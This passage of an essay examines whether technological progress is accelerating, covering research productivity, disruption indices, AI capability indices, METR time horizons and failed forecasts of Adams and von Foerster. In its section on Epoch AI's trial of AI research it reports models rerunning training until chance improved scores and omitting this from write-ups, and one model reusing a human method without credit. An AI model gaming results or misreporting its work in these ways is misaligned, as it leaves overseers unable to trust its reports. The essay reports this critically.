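Research productivity also fell by about 5% a year for crop yields, and at a similar rate for reducing deaths from cancer and heart disease. It fell in more than 85% of the companies that Bloom and colleagues studied. But research productivity might still be constant across the whole economy if inventors kept opening new fields while each existing one got harder, as when optical fibre took over from electrical cable.

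To test this, Bloom and colleagues compared American research effort with growth in total factor productivity, the output an economy gets from a given amount of labour and capital. Between the 1930s and the early twenty-first century, effort rose 23-fold and research productivity fell 41-fold. The comparison is rough because their measure of research includes spending on software, books and films and leaves out research abroad. But these flaws would have to be very large to explain a 41-fold fall. Nintil also cites a 2020 follow-up by Böeing and Hünermund, who applied the same method outside the United States and found a similar pattern.

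### Innovations per head

Jonathan Huebner, a physicist at an American naval weapons centre, argued in *A possible declining trend for worldwide innovation* (2005) that innovation had been declining since the nineteenth century. He took about 7,200 events from a published history of science and technology and divided the number in each year by world population. The curve he fitted to the results peaks in 1873. He concluded that technology had reached 85% of its economic limit and would reach 95% in 2038.

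The decline Huebner found is in innovations per person, and world population nearly quadrupled during the twentieth century. He acknowledged that the twentieth century had produced more innovations in total than the nineteenth. By his formula, the yearly total rose from about 21 in 1873, when the per-person rate peaked, to about 41 around 1980, then fell to about 34 in 2004.

Dividing the number of innovations by population measures research productivity as if everyone alive were a researcher. Modis (2005) argued in a reply, *Discussion of Huebner Article*, that the people who produce innovations were a shrinking share of the world's population. If most population growth is in countries that do little research, innovations per head will fall even if no inventor becomes less productive.

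Huebner had anticipated this problem and also calculated the number of patents granted to Americans per head of the US population, a rate that peaked in 1916. Bailey (2005) reports in *Creative Accounting* that this rate had halved by 1985 but was back to 75% of the peak by 1999. John Smart, president of the Acceleration Studies Foundation, pointed out that newer data put it at 95% of the peak.

Patent counts, however, are poor evidence of either acceleration or slowdown. Their effects range from none to changing whole industries, and ITIF's *Is Technological Change Speeding Up?* (2013) points out that companies may file more patents to defend themselves against rivals. The same caution applies to the record 3.7 million applications filed worldwide in 2024, reported in WIPO's *Patents highlights*. Applicants in China contributed the largest part of that year's increase.

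Smart also objected that Huebner's list missed progress within existing products. The car appears as one major innovation, although a Toyota Prius uses very different technology from a Model T. Huebner thought the list gave too much weight to recent decades, since it included 37 events involving space shuttle missions. Both complaints concern what counts as one innovation, which is also a problem for Kurzweil's milestones.

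The figure of 85% is weaker still. Huebner fitted a bell-shaped curve and treated the area under it as the limit of technology, but the area under any such curve is finite, so the fit would imply a limit whether or not one exists.

### Are papers and patents less disruptive?

In 2023, Michael Park, Erin Leahey and Russell Funk reported in *Nature* that scientific papers and patents had become much less disruptive over several decades. By disruptive they meant work that makes earlier work obsolete instead of building on it. Their index looks at the works published in the five years after a paper and counts three groups:

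- F, the works that cite the paper but none of its references;
- B, the works that cite both the paper and at least one of its references;
- R, the works that cite at least one of its references but not the paper.

The index is then

CD = (F − B) / (F + B + R).

If six later works cite only the paper, two cite it together with its references, and two cite only its references, the index is (6 − 2)/10, or 0.4. A score of 1 means that every later work cited the paper and none of its references, and −1 means that every later work cited both.

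A paper with no recorded references scores 1 if anyone cites it, because B and R are both zero. Holst, Algaba and colleagues (2024), in *Dataset Artefacts are the Hidden Drivers of the Declining Disruptiveness in Science*, found that a software bug had hidden the works with a score of 1 from two charts in the *Nature* paper, though not from its calculations. The hidden works were 972,161 papers and 142,362 patents. Without them, the decline almost disappeared for papers and shrank substantially for patents.

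Most of these works probably got their scores because the databases were missing their references. Holst and colleagues checked the originals of a random sample with no recorded references and found that 93% of the papers and 98% of the patents did cite earlier work. They concluded that the curve fell because record-keeping improved.

Park, Leahey and Funk (2025) replied in *Robust Evidence for Declining Disruptiveness*. They accepted that the charts were wrong but not that the decline was an artefact. They found that about a fifth of the works they could check in their critics' main database were not research. The database included 456 *For Dummies* guides and several Dr. Seuss books, which have no references. When they excluded every work without references, average disruptiveness still fell by about 16 percentile points between 1945 and 2010.

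The poor quality of that database doesn't fully answer the criticism, because Holst and colleagues had also removed the top-scoring papers from the data used in *Nature*. But removing them all is too strict a test, because it would also hide a real decline in disruptive papers. Missing references therefore probably exaggerated the original decline without causing all of it.

Longer reference lists can lower the index even when the records are complete, because more later works will cite at least one of the references. If R rises from 2 to 92 in the example above, the index falls from 0.4 to 0.04, although the paper's own citations haven't changed. *The Disruption Index Measures Displacement Between a Paper and Its Most Cited Reference* (2025) therefore recommends using the index's sign rather than its average. The sign doesn't depend on R, but longer lists can also raise B, since works that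 cite the paper are more likely to cite one of its references too.

Differences between countries also suggest that the index depends heavily on citing habits. Larrègue and Gingras (2026), in *The disruption index does not measure scientific innovation*, examined a study that used a closely related index to argue that older scientists are less disruptive. In that study's data, Iraq and Nigeria ranked as the most disruptive countries, with positive scores for more than 55% of their papers, compared with 27% in China. Larrègue and Gingras suggest that researchers in small or poorly funded systems may cite local work instead of the international literature. This doesn't prove that the decline over time is spurious, but citing habits have also changed during that time.

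For this reason, evidence from outside citation data matters more. *Is Innovation Becoming Less Disruptive?* (Wu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) lists 105 studies, most of which report a decline. Park, Leahey and Funk helped write it, so it is not an independent review. One of the studies analysed the text of American patents and found that their average disruptive potential had fallen to about a quarter of its peak by 2010. Others found declines among mobile phones, cars and Japanese woodblock prints. The product studies may have a version of the missing-reference problem, since the first phones in a database have no recorded predecessors.

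The list also includes exceptions. One study found that AI research became more disruptive after 2014, though another found that AI patents became less so. A third found stable trends between 1995 and 2015 after adjusting for other changes. In a study of 41 million papers, the share with positive scores fell from nearly 50% in 1965 to under 20% in 2020, but the number of highly disruptive papers remained stable. On those figures, science produced as many breakthroughs as before, but many more other papers.

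### A grandmother's lifetime and the speed of adoption

In *Singular Simplicity* (2008), the philosopher Alfred Nordmann compared his own life with his grandmother's. She was born in the 1880s, died in the 1960s, and saw the arrival of electric light, telephones, cars, aeroplanes, antibiotics, nuclear power and the computer. Child mortality in industrialised countries fell by 80% during her lifetime. Nordmann, born in 1956, had seen the growth of information technology and the contraceptive pill, but thought that most of the newer advances had hardly affected his life. According to American Affairs, the energy scholar Vaclav Smil similarly regards the burst of invention in the nineteenth and twentieth centuries as a one-off and the slower pace since then as a return to normal.

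Nordmann's comparison is somewhat persuasive because people usually give more weight to the recent past. As ITIF notes, few now remember the audio cassette or the computer mouse as amazing novelties of the 1960s. But Nordmann compared a whole life of about 80 years with the first 52 years of his own. A reader who at first agreed with him went on to list dozens of changes since about 1957, including pacemakers, MRI scanners, satellite navigation and container shipping.

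His figure for child mortality also shows how much the choice of scale matters. Suppose deaths fall by 80%, from 200 per thousand children to 40. A second fall of 80%, to 8 per thousand, saves 32 children per thousand instead of 160. Once a technology has solved most of a problem, further progress at the same percentage rate will change fewer lives.

People do seem to take up some new products faster than before. *The Rapid Adoption of Generative AI* (St. Louis Fed, 2024) reports that nearly 40% of Americans aged 18 to 64 used generative AI within two years of its first mass-market product, ChatGPT. The internet took about five years to reach a similar level and personal computers about twelve. *Generative Artificial Intelligence, Adoption Rate Overall*, by Bick, Blandin and Deming, gives a newer figure from the same survey, 61.8% in the second quarter of 2026. By contrast, in 1924, about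 four decades after the first cars appeared, Nordmann's grandmother was one of the first people in her neighbourhood to own one.

Adoption speed measures how quickly people start using a product, which depends on its price and on what they already own. Anyone with a phone or computer could try ChatGPT at once, whereas electric light required power stations and wiring. Generative AI could spread quickly because computers and the internet had already spread, more slowly, before it. Measured adoption speed also depends on the start date. The comparison counts internet adoption from 1995, when the network opened to commercial traffic, although people had already used it for years.

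The results also vary with who counts as a user. Allen (2026), in *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy*, reports that about 18% of American firms had adopted AI by the end of 2025, while about 41% of workers used generative AI at work. In a February 2026 Pew Research Center survey, about a quarter of American adults used chatbots daily.

None of these figures measures how much a product changes its users' lives. In 2024, when nearly 40% of working-age adults used generative AI, researchers at the St. Louis Fed estimated that it assisted with between 0.5% and 3.5% of working hours and could raise labour productivity by 0.1% to 0.9%. The technology has improved a great deal since that early estimate, but the estimate illustrates that a technology can be widely adopted while its economic effect is still small. Faster adoption is a reasonable reply to the claim that new technology now takes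 longer to reach people, but it doesn't answer Nordmann's question about how much difference the technology makes once it arrives.

### Which kind of acceleration is in doubt

Nordmann denies absolute acceleration because he thinks recent decades changed daily life less than earlier ones did. His view is compatible with rapid gains in technical performance, since a processor can become a thousand times faster while its owner's life changes only a little.

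Huebner's counts can support different conclusions, depending on how much each innovation is assumed to improve technology. Huebner measures the level of technology by adding innovations together, which assumes that each contributes a fixed amount. On that assumption, yearly gains have shrunk since about 1980, so even absolute acceleration has ended. But if each innovation improves technology by a fixed percentage, as Bloom and colleagues assume, the same counts imply proportional acceleration between 1873 and 1980, when the percentage growth rate nearly doubled, followed by a slowdown.

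Declining disruptiveness does not directly contradict either kind of acceleration, because work that builds on earlier designs can improve performance just as well as work that replaces them. Chips improved largely this way for decades. But if the number of highly disruptive papers has been stable, breakthroughs have not become more frequent, despite a vast increase in research.

Bloom and colleagues report that the growth rate of economy-wide total factor productivity fell by almost half between the 1930s and the early twenty-first century. This is the clearest evidence against proportional acceleration, although yearly gains could still have increased in absolute terms.

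The chip figures can't be used to test for acceleration in the same way, because Bloom and colleagues assumed steady growth of 35% a year. But they count against the idea that better technology makes each further percentage improvement easier. Growth can still speed up if research effort rises faster than research productivity falls, but for chips an 18-fold increase in research effort only kept growth steady.

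## AI capabilities from 2023 to 2026

AI could supply the extra research effort that further progress seems to need, if models learn to do research themselves. It is also the technology that people now most often describe as accelerating. Two measures cover most of the period from 2023 to 2026, and we can use them to check whether AI was accelerating without predicting when it will reach any particular level.

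### How the Epoch Capabilities Index works

A benchmark is a fixed set of test questions or tasks for AI models. It rarely stays useful for long, because early models fail nearly all of it and later ones pass nearly all of it. Epoch AI gets round this by combining nearly 40 benchmarks into one scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index. The method comes from educational testing. Each model has an ability, θ. Each question has a difficulty, b, and a number, a, for how sharply it separates strong models from weak ones. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) gives the formula for a similar index of mathematics:

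chance of a correct answer = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b))).

With a = 1, a model whose ability equals the question's difficulty answers correctly half the time. One more unit of ability raises this to 73%, and two more units raise it to 88%. A computer then searches for the abilities and difficulties that best reproduce the actual scores. This makes it possible to compare two models that never took the same test, as long as other models took both.

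The scale has no natural starting point, so Epoch AI sets it by assigning 130 points to Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 150 to GPT-5. The last two scores in the table come from Epoch AI's newsletter of 11 November 2026.

| Best model at the time | Released | Score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 126 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | June 2024 | 130 |
| o1 | December 2024 | 143 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 150 |
| GPT-5.2 Pro | December 2025 | 155 |
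| Claude Fable 5 | June 2026 | 162 |
| GPT-6 Astra | by October 2026 | 169 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | November 2026 | 174 |

In September 2024 OpenAI released the first reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. Epoch AI finds that the best score has since risen by about 14 points a year, compared with about 6 points a year for non-reasoning models.

An earlier analysis by Epoch AI assumed that the rate of progress changed only once, and estimated that it rose in April 2024 from about 8 points a year to about 15. The first reasoning model came five months later, so either the date is imprecise or something else also contributed to the acceleration. The analysis used some data from before 2023, which Epoch AI considers highly uncertain. Epoch AI also acknowledges that a real acceleration may be more gradual than a single break.

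*Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* tested the point more thoroughly in April 2026. It fitted eight curves, from a straight line to a hyperbola, to four measures of AI capability and, as in Roodman's hindcasts, checked how well each curve predicted results that weren't used to fit it. For three of the measures, the best predictor was a pair of straight lines, one for reasoning models and one for other models. The line for reasoning models started higher and was two to three times as steep. But several smoothly accelerating curves also predicted the results well. As with early computers and small arms, the figures show that progress sped up, but not whether it did so once or continuously.

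The fourth measure, based on the WeirdML benchmark, showed no acceleration. Models taking it get only five attempts to submit working code and have no outside tools. Its data cover only about a year before reasoning models appeared, so it could have missed a change. However, the three measures that showed acceleration mostly test programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answers. AI companies can train models on such tasks with reinforcement learning, automatically rewarding correct answers. Progress on work that is harder to check may not have sped up as much.

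Companies also release models more often than they used to. GPT-4 led the index for about a year, and Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reported in July that no model since had led for as long. Frequent releases can make progress look faster than it is, but Epoch AI found the same acceleration after spreading each gain evenly over the days between releases.

The five-point jump to the record of 174 is weaker evidence of a further acceleration than it may appear. Epoch AI's trend implied a score of about 168 for that week, with a 90% range from 164.5 to 174, so the record is at the top of the expected range. The jump also followed a lull in which no model released between early June and mid-August beat Claude Fable 5, and the best score fell about two points behind the trend. According to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, Epoch AI also changed its statistical method in early November, so the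 new scores may not be exactly comparable with the trend, which it calculated from September's data.

### METR's time horizon

METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, introduced its time horizon measure in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025). METR timed people with relevant expertise on a set of tasks, gave models the same tasks and worked out how the models' success rate fell as the tasks got longer. A model's 50% time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long it takes those people, that the model completes half the time.

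If a model completes 80% of the tasks that take people 15 minutes, 50% of those that take two hours and 20% of those that take 16 hours, its time horizon is two hours. The model itself may need only a few minutes for a two-hour task, and it still fails many shorter ones.

*My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (Greenblatt, August 2025) compares doubling times for different periods. The last figure in the table comes from *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026), which summarises a report in MIT Technology Review.

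| Period | Time horizon doubles every | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|
| Long-run average, as of August 2025 | 210 days | 3.3-fold |
| 2024 | 185 days | 3.9-fold |
| January to August 2025 | 135 days | 6.5-fold |
| METR's chart before its update of November 2026 | four months | 8-fold |

Shrinking doubling times like these mean proportional acceleration, though Greenblatt concluded only that progress in 2025 was probably somewhat faster than before.

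The measure has become much less precise as models have improved. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, explains that METR had few very long tasks and had often guessed how long people would need for them. Claude Opus 4.5 had a horizon of about five hours. For Claude Opus 4.6, released two and a half months later, METR estimated about 12 hours, with an error range of 5.3 to 66 hours. The 12-hour estimate implies that the horizon doubled in two months, but the doubling time would be three weeks at the top of the range and about two and a half years at the bottom. METR (2026) warned in June that its measurement of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol depended heavily on its own choices in the analysis.

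*Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (Ge, Bastani and Bastani, 2026) argues that the same METR results show a slowdown. It fits them with an S-curve whose inflection point, after which gains shrink, has already passed. The simplest version is a symmetrical S-curve, which levels off at twice its height at the inflection point. If the horizon in hours followed such a curve and had passed that point by the time it reached five hours, it could never exceed ten. The estimate of 12 hours for Opus 4.6 counts against this, but the margin of error is too wide to rule that version out.

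In November 2026, METR added longer and more open-ended tasks and found that some capabilities were still improving exponentially. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), its update, adds that they are getting harder to measure. Models did worse on work that required judgement. When METR asked them to design new tests for AI, its staff judged none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

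### Points and hours

Unlike time horizons, index points have no true zero. A rise from 150 to 164 is 9%, but it would have been 28% if Epoch AI had set its two reference models at 30 and 50 instead of 130 and 150. The index therefore can't show proportional acceleration, and it can show absolute acceleration only if each point represents an equal amount of progress.

It is also doubtful that equal steps on the index represent equal gains in ability. *General capability* notes that someone whose chance of outscoring you on a maths test rises from 50% to 73% to 88% has not necessarily gained two equal units of mathematical ability. Equal steps in the index's formula produce these percentages.

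To compare the two measures, Epoch AI takes the logarithm of the time horizon. The index and that logarithm don't rise exactly in step. When Epoch AI looked for a single break in each measure, it found that the index had sped up by 90% and the time horizon by only 40%. If the two rose exactly in step, a steady 14 points a year would correspond to a constant doubling time, and the change from 6 points a year to 14 would mean that the doubling time fell by more than half. The same change would then be absolute acceleration in points and proportional acceleration in hours.

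### How much of the progress was bought

Both measures track the best model available, without adjusting for what it cost to make. Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic's spending on computing is growing fourfold a year and OpenAI's threefold. Anthropic spent $433 million in 2023 and nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone. These figures include the cost of running models for customers, so they overstate spending on making better models.

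If gaining 14 points a year requires a budget that quadruples every year, each year's gain costs four times as much as the last, and research productivity as Bloom and colleagues define it is falling steeply. Measured in hours of time horizon per dollar, productivity is rising, because a horizon that doubles every four months grows eightfold a year while the budget grows fourfold. Bloom's chip figures also depend on the unit, with productivity falling when progress is measured in percentage growth and rising when it is measured in transistors.

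A budget that grows at a constant rate can explain steady progress in the index but not acceleration. Suppose each fourfold increase in computing adds 14 points. Computing would have to grow sixteenfold every year to raise the pace to 28 points a year on its own. Faster hiring could also raise the pace.

METR examined these explanations during eleven weeks at Anthropic, where its staff interviewed about fifteen employees and studied internal data on test scores, computing, staff numbers and use of AI. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports the main results. Since October 2025, Anthropic's models had gained points on the company's own version of the index 1.9 times as fast as in the previous year and a half, with a margin of error from 1.5 to 2.8. METR guessed that AI's help with research accounted for about 80% of the current speed-up,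 and everything else, including new staff, for the rest. Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) notes that METR was also confident that faster growth in training computation did not explain the speed-up.

This is the most direct evidence so far that AI is speeding up its own development, but outsiders can't check much of it. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Other reasonable methods give factors between 1.1 and 2.9 instead of 1.9, and the factor falls to 1.4 when METR includes models from all developers. One possible reason for the lower figure is that Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, which would make its later progress look faster than it was. Another is that other companies tune their models more closely to the tests.

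The figure of 80% is a judgement, because nobody has a good way to measure AI's contribution. The ideal experiment would compare researchers working with and without AI, but an accurate one is very difficult to run (METR, 2026). Companies often point to how much code their staff now produce, but an online discussion of a post by Thomas Kwa of METR shows why this can mislead. If coding takes half of a researcher's time and AI makes it instantaneous, the researcher can finish at most twice as many projects, unless AI speeds up the other half too. A company that produces many times more code may be trying out more ideas without finding good ones any more often.

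### Epoch AI's trial of research by AI

*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a more direct test of whether models can improve AI by themselves. The test was based on a recent paper in which human researchers had found a better way to train models, by having a model learn from its own earlier mistakes. Epoch AI asked GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 to invent their own training methods that would beat a strong existing one. Each model had 3,000 hours of GPU time and no internet access, and neither had seen the paper.

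GPT-5.6 Sol's method achieved 35% of the human method's gain on a generous reading. But it made training much slower, and adjusting for this reduces the figure to 15%. Even that gain seems to have come from older methods Sol already had access to. Claude Fable 5's method did not improve performance.

Both models exaggerated what they had done. They repeated almost identical training runs until chance produced a better score, although they had identified in their recorded reasoning that this would inflate the results. Fable 5 described its repeats as "purely to fish for better checkpoints". Its write-up mentioned them only in passing, and Sol's omitted them. A human researcher would therefore have to check everything such a model reports, which reduces the time saved by using it.

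Two newer models, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, had probably seen the paper during training. GPT-6 Astra scored highest by partly rebuilding the human method, without acknowledging it. Claude Fable 5.1 also tried the method but gave up after several failed experiments. Neither matched the original result, so coming up with ideas was not the only difficulty.

The comparison was demanding because Owen and Bye chose a human method that had already succeeded. Most human attempts to invent such a method probably fail too. A fairer comparison would give several human teams the same task and the same 3,000 hours. The trial also covered only one problem.

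Other trials had similar results, however. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis et al., 2026), AI agents spent six days on the central questions of two unpublished papers, whose authors then graded the results. The agents did all the engineering without help but made no substantial progress on the questions. Prime Intellect, an AI company, ran similar experiments and found large differences between models, but none produced a fundamentally new method.

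These results are compatible with METR's finding at Anthropic. People there can choose the questions and judge the answers while models write the code and run the experiments, which could speed up research considerably before any model can do it alone. Anthropic described a similar division of work in June 2026. According to The Decoder, it said that Claude could handle the incremental work between major changes of approach, but that no AI could yet design its own successor without human help.

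### Ramez Naam's case against a runaway loop

Many people in the industry expect that an AI able to do so would set off an intelligence explosion. The futurist and novelist Ramez Naam doubts it. In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (2026), he estimates that the feedback would have to be five to ten times stronger just to sustain itself. He still expects AI to improve faster than almost any other technology.

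Suppose people, chips and money produce one unit of progress, the resulting better AI adds r more units, those lead to another r² units, and so on. If r is below 1, each round adds less than the one before, and the total is 1/(1 − r). Naam in effect puts r between 0.1 and 0.2, which gives a total of 1.11 to 1.25 units. If r is 1, the sum has no limit, and progress continues without further outside input.

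His reasons resemble those of Bloom and colleagues. Progress gets harder as the easier ideas run out, and keeping up the pace takes exponentially more resources, so it may take better AI just to prevent a slowdown. Writing in September 2026, he also saw no sign of runaway acceleration, though he called for better data and noted that forecasters had repeatedly underestimated AI.

METR's assessment appeared six weeks later, and people who expect self-improvement took it as strong support for their view. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz argued that a doubled pace was what one would expect on the way to full self-improvement, and that nothing obvious stood in the way. He allowed that the estimates could be wrong or that a bottleneck could still appear. Lorica likewise reports that METR found no clear bottleneck that would stop the acceleration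 over the next year.

If progress is 1.9 times as fast as before and AI accounts for 80% of the increase, AI alone has raised the pace to about 1.7 times its earlier level, which implies an r of about 0.4 by a simple calculation. METR's lower figure of 1.4 for all developers gives an r of about 0.25. Both values of r are above Naam's range but well below 1. They may be too low, because AI was already speeding up progress a little in the earlier period.

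The disagreement is therefore mostly about whether r will rise. It should rise as models take over more of the research, and fall as improvements get harder to find. One estimate for one company can't show which effect is stronger. Nor can the 2024 jump, which came before models could do much research and coincided with a new training method. Repeated estimates would be more informative, especially if spending on computing grew more slowly and progress had to rely less on it.

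### The proofs of November 2026

Mathematics offers the most striking evidence of how quickly AI has improved. Epoch AI's mathematics index, which compares models up to early 2026, still relies partly on problems like those in high-school competitions. In November 2026, AI helped prove the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers that had been open since 1859.

Later that month Anthropic and then OpenAI released AI-written proofs of another famous conjecture, VP ≠ VNP. It concerns the determinant and the permanent, two quantities calculated from a square table of numbers, whose definitions differ only in some plus and minus signs. The determinant can be calculated efficiently, and the proofs establish that no efficient method using only additions and multiplications exists for the permanent. The question had been open since the late 1970s. The computer scientist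 Scott Aaronson wrote in a November blog post that both proofs come with versions for Lean, a program that checks every logical step. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) reports that its new model also took 30 hours to translate the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem into a form that a computer can check.

People had worked on these problems for decades, so the proofs show that AI reached a very high level in mathematics within a few years. They are weaker evidence that its progress was still accelerating. A proof either works or doesn't, so a model that improves steadily will solve no famous problems for years and then, if several are about equally hard, solve several at once. Counting such successes afterwards also has the same difficulties as Kurzweil's milestones. A better test would start from a list of open problems that mathematicians drew up in, say,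 2020, and count how many of them AI solved each year.

Mathematics also suits AI unusually well because computers can check proofs, which helps in both training and using models, and because the work requires no laboratory, factory or clinical trial. Models are less impressive at ordinary work. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on real tasks from Epoch AI's office. None met the standard Epoch AI expects of an employee, not even the two models that lead its index.

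Even if AI had sped up at every kind of task, it would be only one technology, and one that people study closely, as they did computing, because it is improving so fast. AI could still speed up technology in general if it became a research tool in other fields, and then improvement rates that have been steady for decades should start to rise. Magee and colleagues chose the 28 domains they measured before anyone could know which ones AI would help, so those domains would make a good test. Electrical transmission, for example, improved by about 14% a year. A lasting rise to 25% there and in most of the other slow domains would be hard to explain as a peculiarity of software. Neither the hardware behind AI nor the productivity statistics show such a rise yet.

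## Three forecasts whose dates have passed

It is too early to tell whether AI will speed up technology in general, but some older forecasts of acceleration can now be checked. Henry Adams calculated that human thought would reach its limit in 1921, or in about 2025 under a different assumption. Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues published a formula that predicted world population would become infinite on 13 November 2026. Ray Kurzweil expected $1,000 to buy as much computing power as a human brain by about 2023.

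Forecasts like these combine a trend, a curve that extends it, and usually a threshold at which some event is expected. Suppose a machine's speed is 1 today and has been doubling every year, and someone predicts that it will translate novels well once its speed reaches 1,000, ten years from now. If the speed reaches 1,000 on time but the translations are still poor, the threshold was wrong and the trend is intact. Suppose instead that the forecaster expected doubling times to keep shrinking and named year six, but the speed kept doubling once a year. Then the curve was wrong, which counts against proportional acceleration, although the yearly gains keep growing. If the speed stops rising in year four, the trend has broken, and neither kind of acceleration continues.

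### Henry Adams and the square root of 300

In *A Law of Acceleration*, the chapter where he used coal to measure progress, Adams predicted that every American who lived into the year 2000 "would know how to control unlimited ...". He later worked out more exact dates in *The Rule of Phase Applied to History*, a January 1909 essay printed in *The Degradation of the Democratic Dogma*.

Adams borrowed the idea of a phase from physical chemistry, where water turns abruptly into steam once it is hot enough. He believed human thought had changed as abruptly around 1600, in the time of Galileo and Bacon, from a religious phase to a mechanical one. He expected an electric phase to follow, and then an "ethereal" one, named after the ether that physicists then believed filled space.

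To date these phases, he needed a rule for how fast thought speeds up. He first tried modelling it on the comet of 1843, which fell towards the Sun, swung round it and flew back out. But the comet gained speed too slowly to match his belief that society's power had doubled ten times between 1800 and 1900. The comparison would also have implied that human progress was already past its fastest point. He therefore turned to electricity and a "law of squares", under which the average motion of each phase is the square of the one before, as in 6, 36 and 1,296. The length of each phase in years is then the square root of the length of the one before. The mechanical phase had lasted 300 years, from 1600 to 1900, so the religious phase must have lasted 90,000 years. The electric phase would last √300, or about 17 years, and the ethereal phase about four, bringing thought to the limit of its possibilities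 in 1921.

Fisher and Severini give Adams's date as 2025 or earlier. The year 2025 comes from a variant in which the mechanical phase lasts a hundred years longer. Adams called the effect on the last phase negligible because it would still last about four years, but its end moves by more than a century. He also said that a physicist might date the end of the mechanical phase to around 1870, when the dynamo came into use. With that date, his rule puts the limit almost two decades before he wrote.

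| End of the mechanical phase | End of the electric phase | Limit of thought |
|---|---|---|
| 1870 | 1886 | 1890 |
| 1900 | 1917 | 1921 |
| 2000 | 2020 | about 2025 |

A worse fault in the calculation is that the square root of a length of time depends on the unit. Three hundred years is 3 centuries, and √3 is 1.73, so the electric phase lasts 173 years and ends in 2073. It is also 3,600 months, and √3,600 is 60, so the phase lasts five years and ends in 1905. Nothing about history makes the year the right unit. Adams's series also never reaches a limit or a mathematical singularity, because further square roots give phases of about 2, 1.4 and 1.2 years, which approach one year but never become shorter than that.

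Thought had clearly not reached its limit by 1921, since quantum mechanics followed within a few years. It is less clear what would have confirmed the forecast, because Adams allowed that the series might end in a long stationary period or in the control of cosmic forces, and he left physicists to try other values if his did not fit.

Adams's failed forecast is almost no evidence about the trend in coal and steam, because he used no figures for either to calculate his dates. Those figures didn't support the law of squares anyway, because power that doubles every ten years grows by the same factor each decade, while the factors in Adams's series are 6, then 36, then 1,296. If the 30,000 horsepower of his 1905 steamer had kept doubling every ten years, a ship in 2025 would have had about 123 million, hundreds of times more than any ship has. That trend would have broken whatever formula Adams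 had used, as one would expect of a single technology.

### Von Foerster's population formula

Von Foerster, Patricia Mora and Lawrence Amiot, all at the University of Illinois, had much better evidence. They collected 24 estimates of world population, from the time of Christ to 1958, and published their analysis in *Science* in November 1960.

They began from the usual way of modelling animal populations. Fruit flies in a milk bottle multiply until they run short of food and space, so their growth rate falls as their number, N, rises. Von Foerster and his colleagues argued that people are different because they can communicate and form coalitions. A larger population may therefore be better at dealing with its environment, and its growth rate may rise:

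growth rate of N = a·N^(1/k), where a and k are constants.

Kremer later reached much the same equation with ideas in place of coalitions. The population estimates gave a k of 0.990, with a margin of error of 0.009, so the growth rate was almost exactly proportional to population. Solving the equation with the fitted numbers gives

N = 179 billion / (2026.87 − t)^0.99,

where t is the calendar year. If we round 0.99 to 1, world population is simply 179 billion divided by the number of years left. It doubles each time half of the remaining time has passed, and becomes infinite when none is left.

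The decimal 0.87 corresponds to 13 November, von Foerster's birthday. *Scientists predicted doomsday for November 13, 2026* (Gibbs, 2026) quotes the mathematical biologist Joel Cohen, who calls the exact day a joke, since the date had a margin of error of five and a half years either way. That margin runs from 2021 to 2032, but world population was far from the curve by 2026. The table compares the formula with the record. Its actual growth figures for 1963 and 1970 are World Bank data from FRED's *Population Growth for World*, and those for 2025 are UN projections given by StatisticsTimes (2025).

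| | Formula | Actual |
|---|---|---|
| Population in 1960 | 2.8 billion | about 3 billion |
| Growth in 1963 | 1.6% a year | 2.1% |
| Growth in 1970 | 1.8% a year | 2.1% |
| Population in July 2025 | 131 billion | 8.2 billion |
| Growth in 2025 | 72% a year | 0.8% |

The growth rate of world population peaked only about three years after the paper appeared. Our World in Data puts the peak at 2.3% in 1963, and the World Bank has 2.1% for the same year. Roodman puts the peak in 1968, but the difference hardly matters, because the World Bank's figure stayed between 2.0% and 2.1% from 1964 to 1970. The rate then declined, so it had stopped rising more than half a century before the date on which the formula reached infinity.

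Yet the formula seemed to work for another thirty years. Willms, in *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026; Is it Really Coming?*, notes that population was ahead of schedule in 1994, halfway to doomsday. The historian Alan MacEachern told Gibbs that the formula's projections began to falter only around 1993. The delay occurred because, as the table shows, population grew faster in the 1960s than the formula required and built up a lead. The formula's growth rate did not pass 2.1% until about 1980, and the lead then took years to disappear. Checking the growth rate would therefore have revealed the problem much sooner than checking only the number of people.

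The formula had also passed a demanding test on past data. Von Foerster and his colleagues calculated that Charlemagne, with the evidence he could have had, would have predicted doomsday to within 300 years, Elizabeth I to within 110 and Napoleon to within 30. Predictions should converge like this if a trend really leads towards a fixed date. Kurzweil's milestone chart can't offer the same support, because a list biased towards its own time would have pointed Charlemagne to the ninth century. Even so, a trend that seemed to have lasted for nineteen centuries broke within a decade of publication. The formula also fails for the distant past, since it puts the first human being about 200 billion years ago, long before the universe began.

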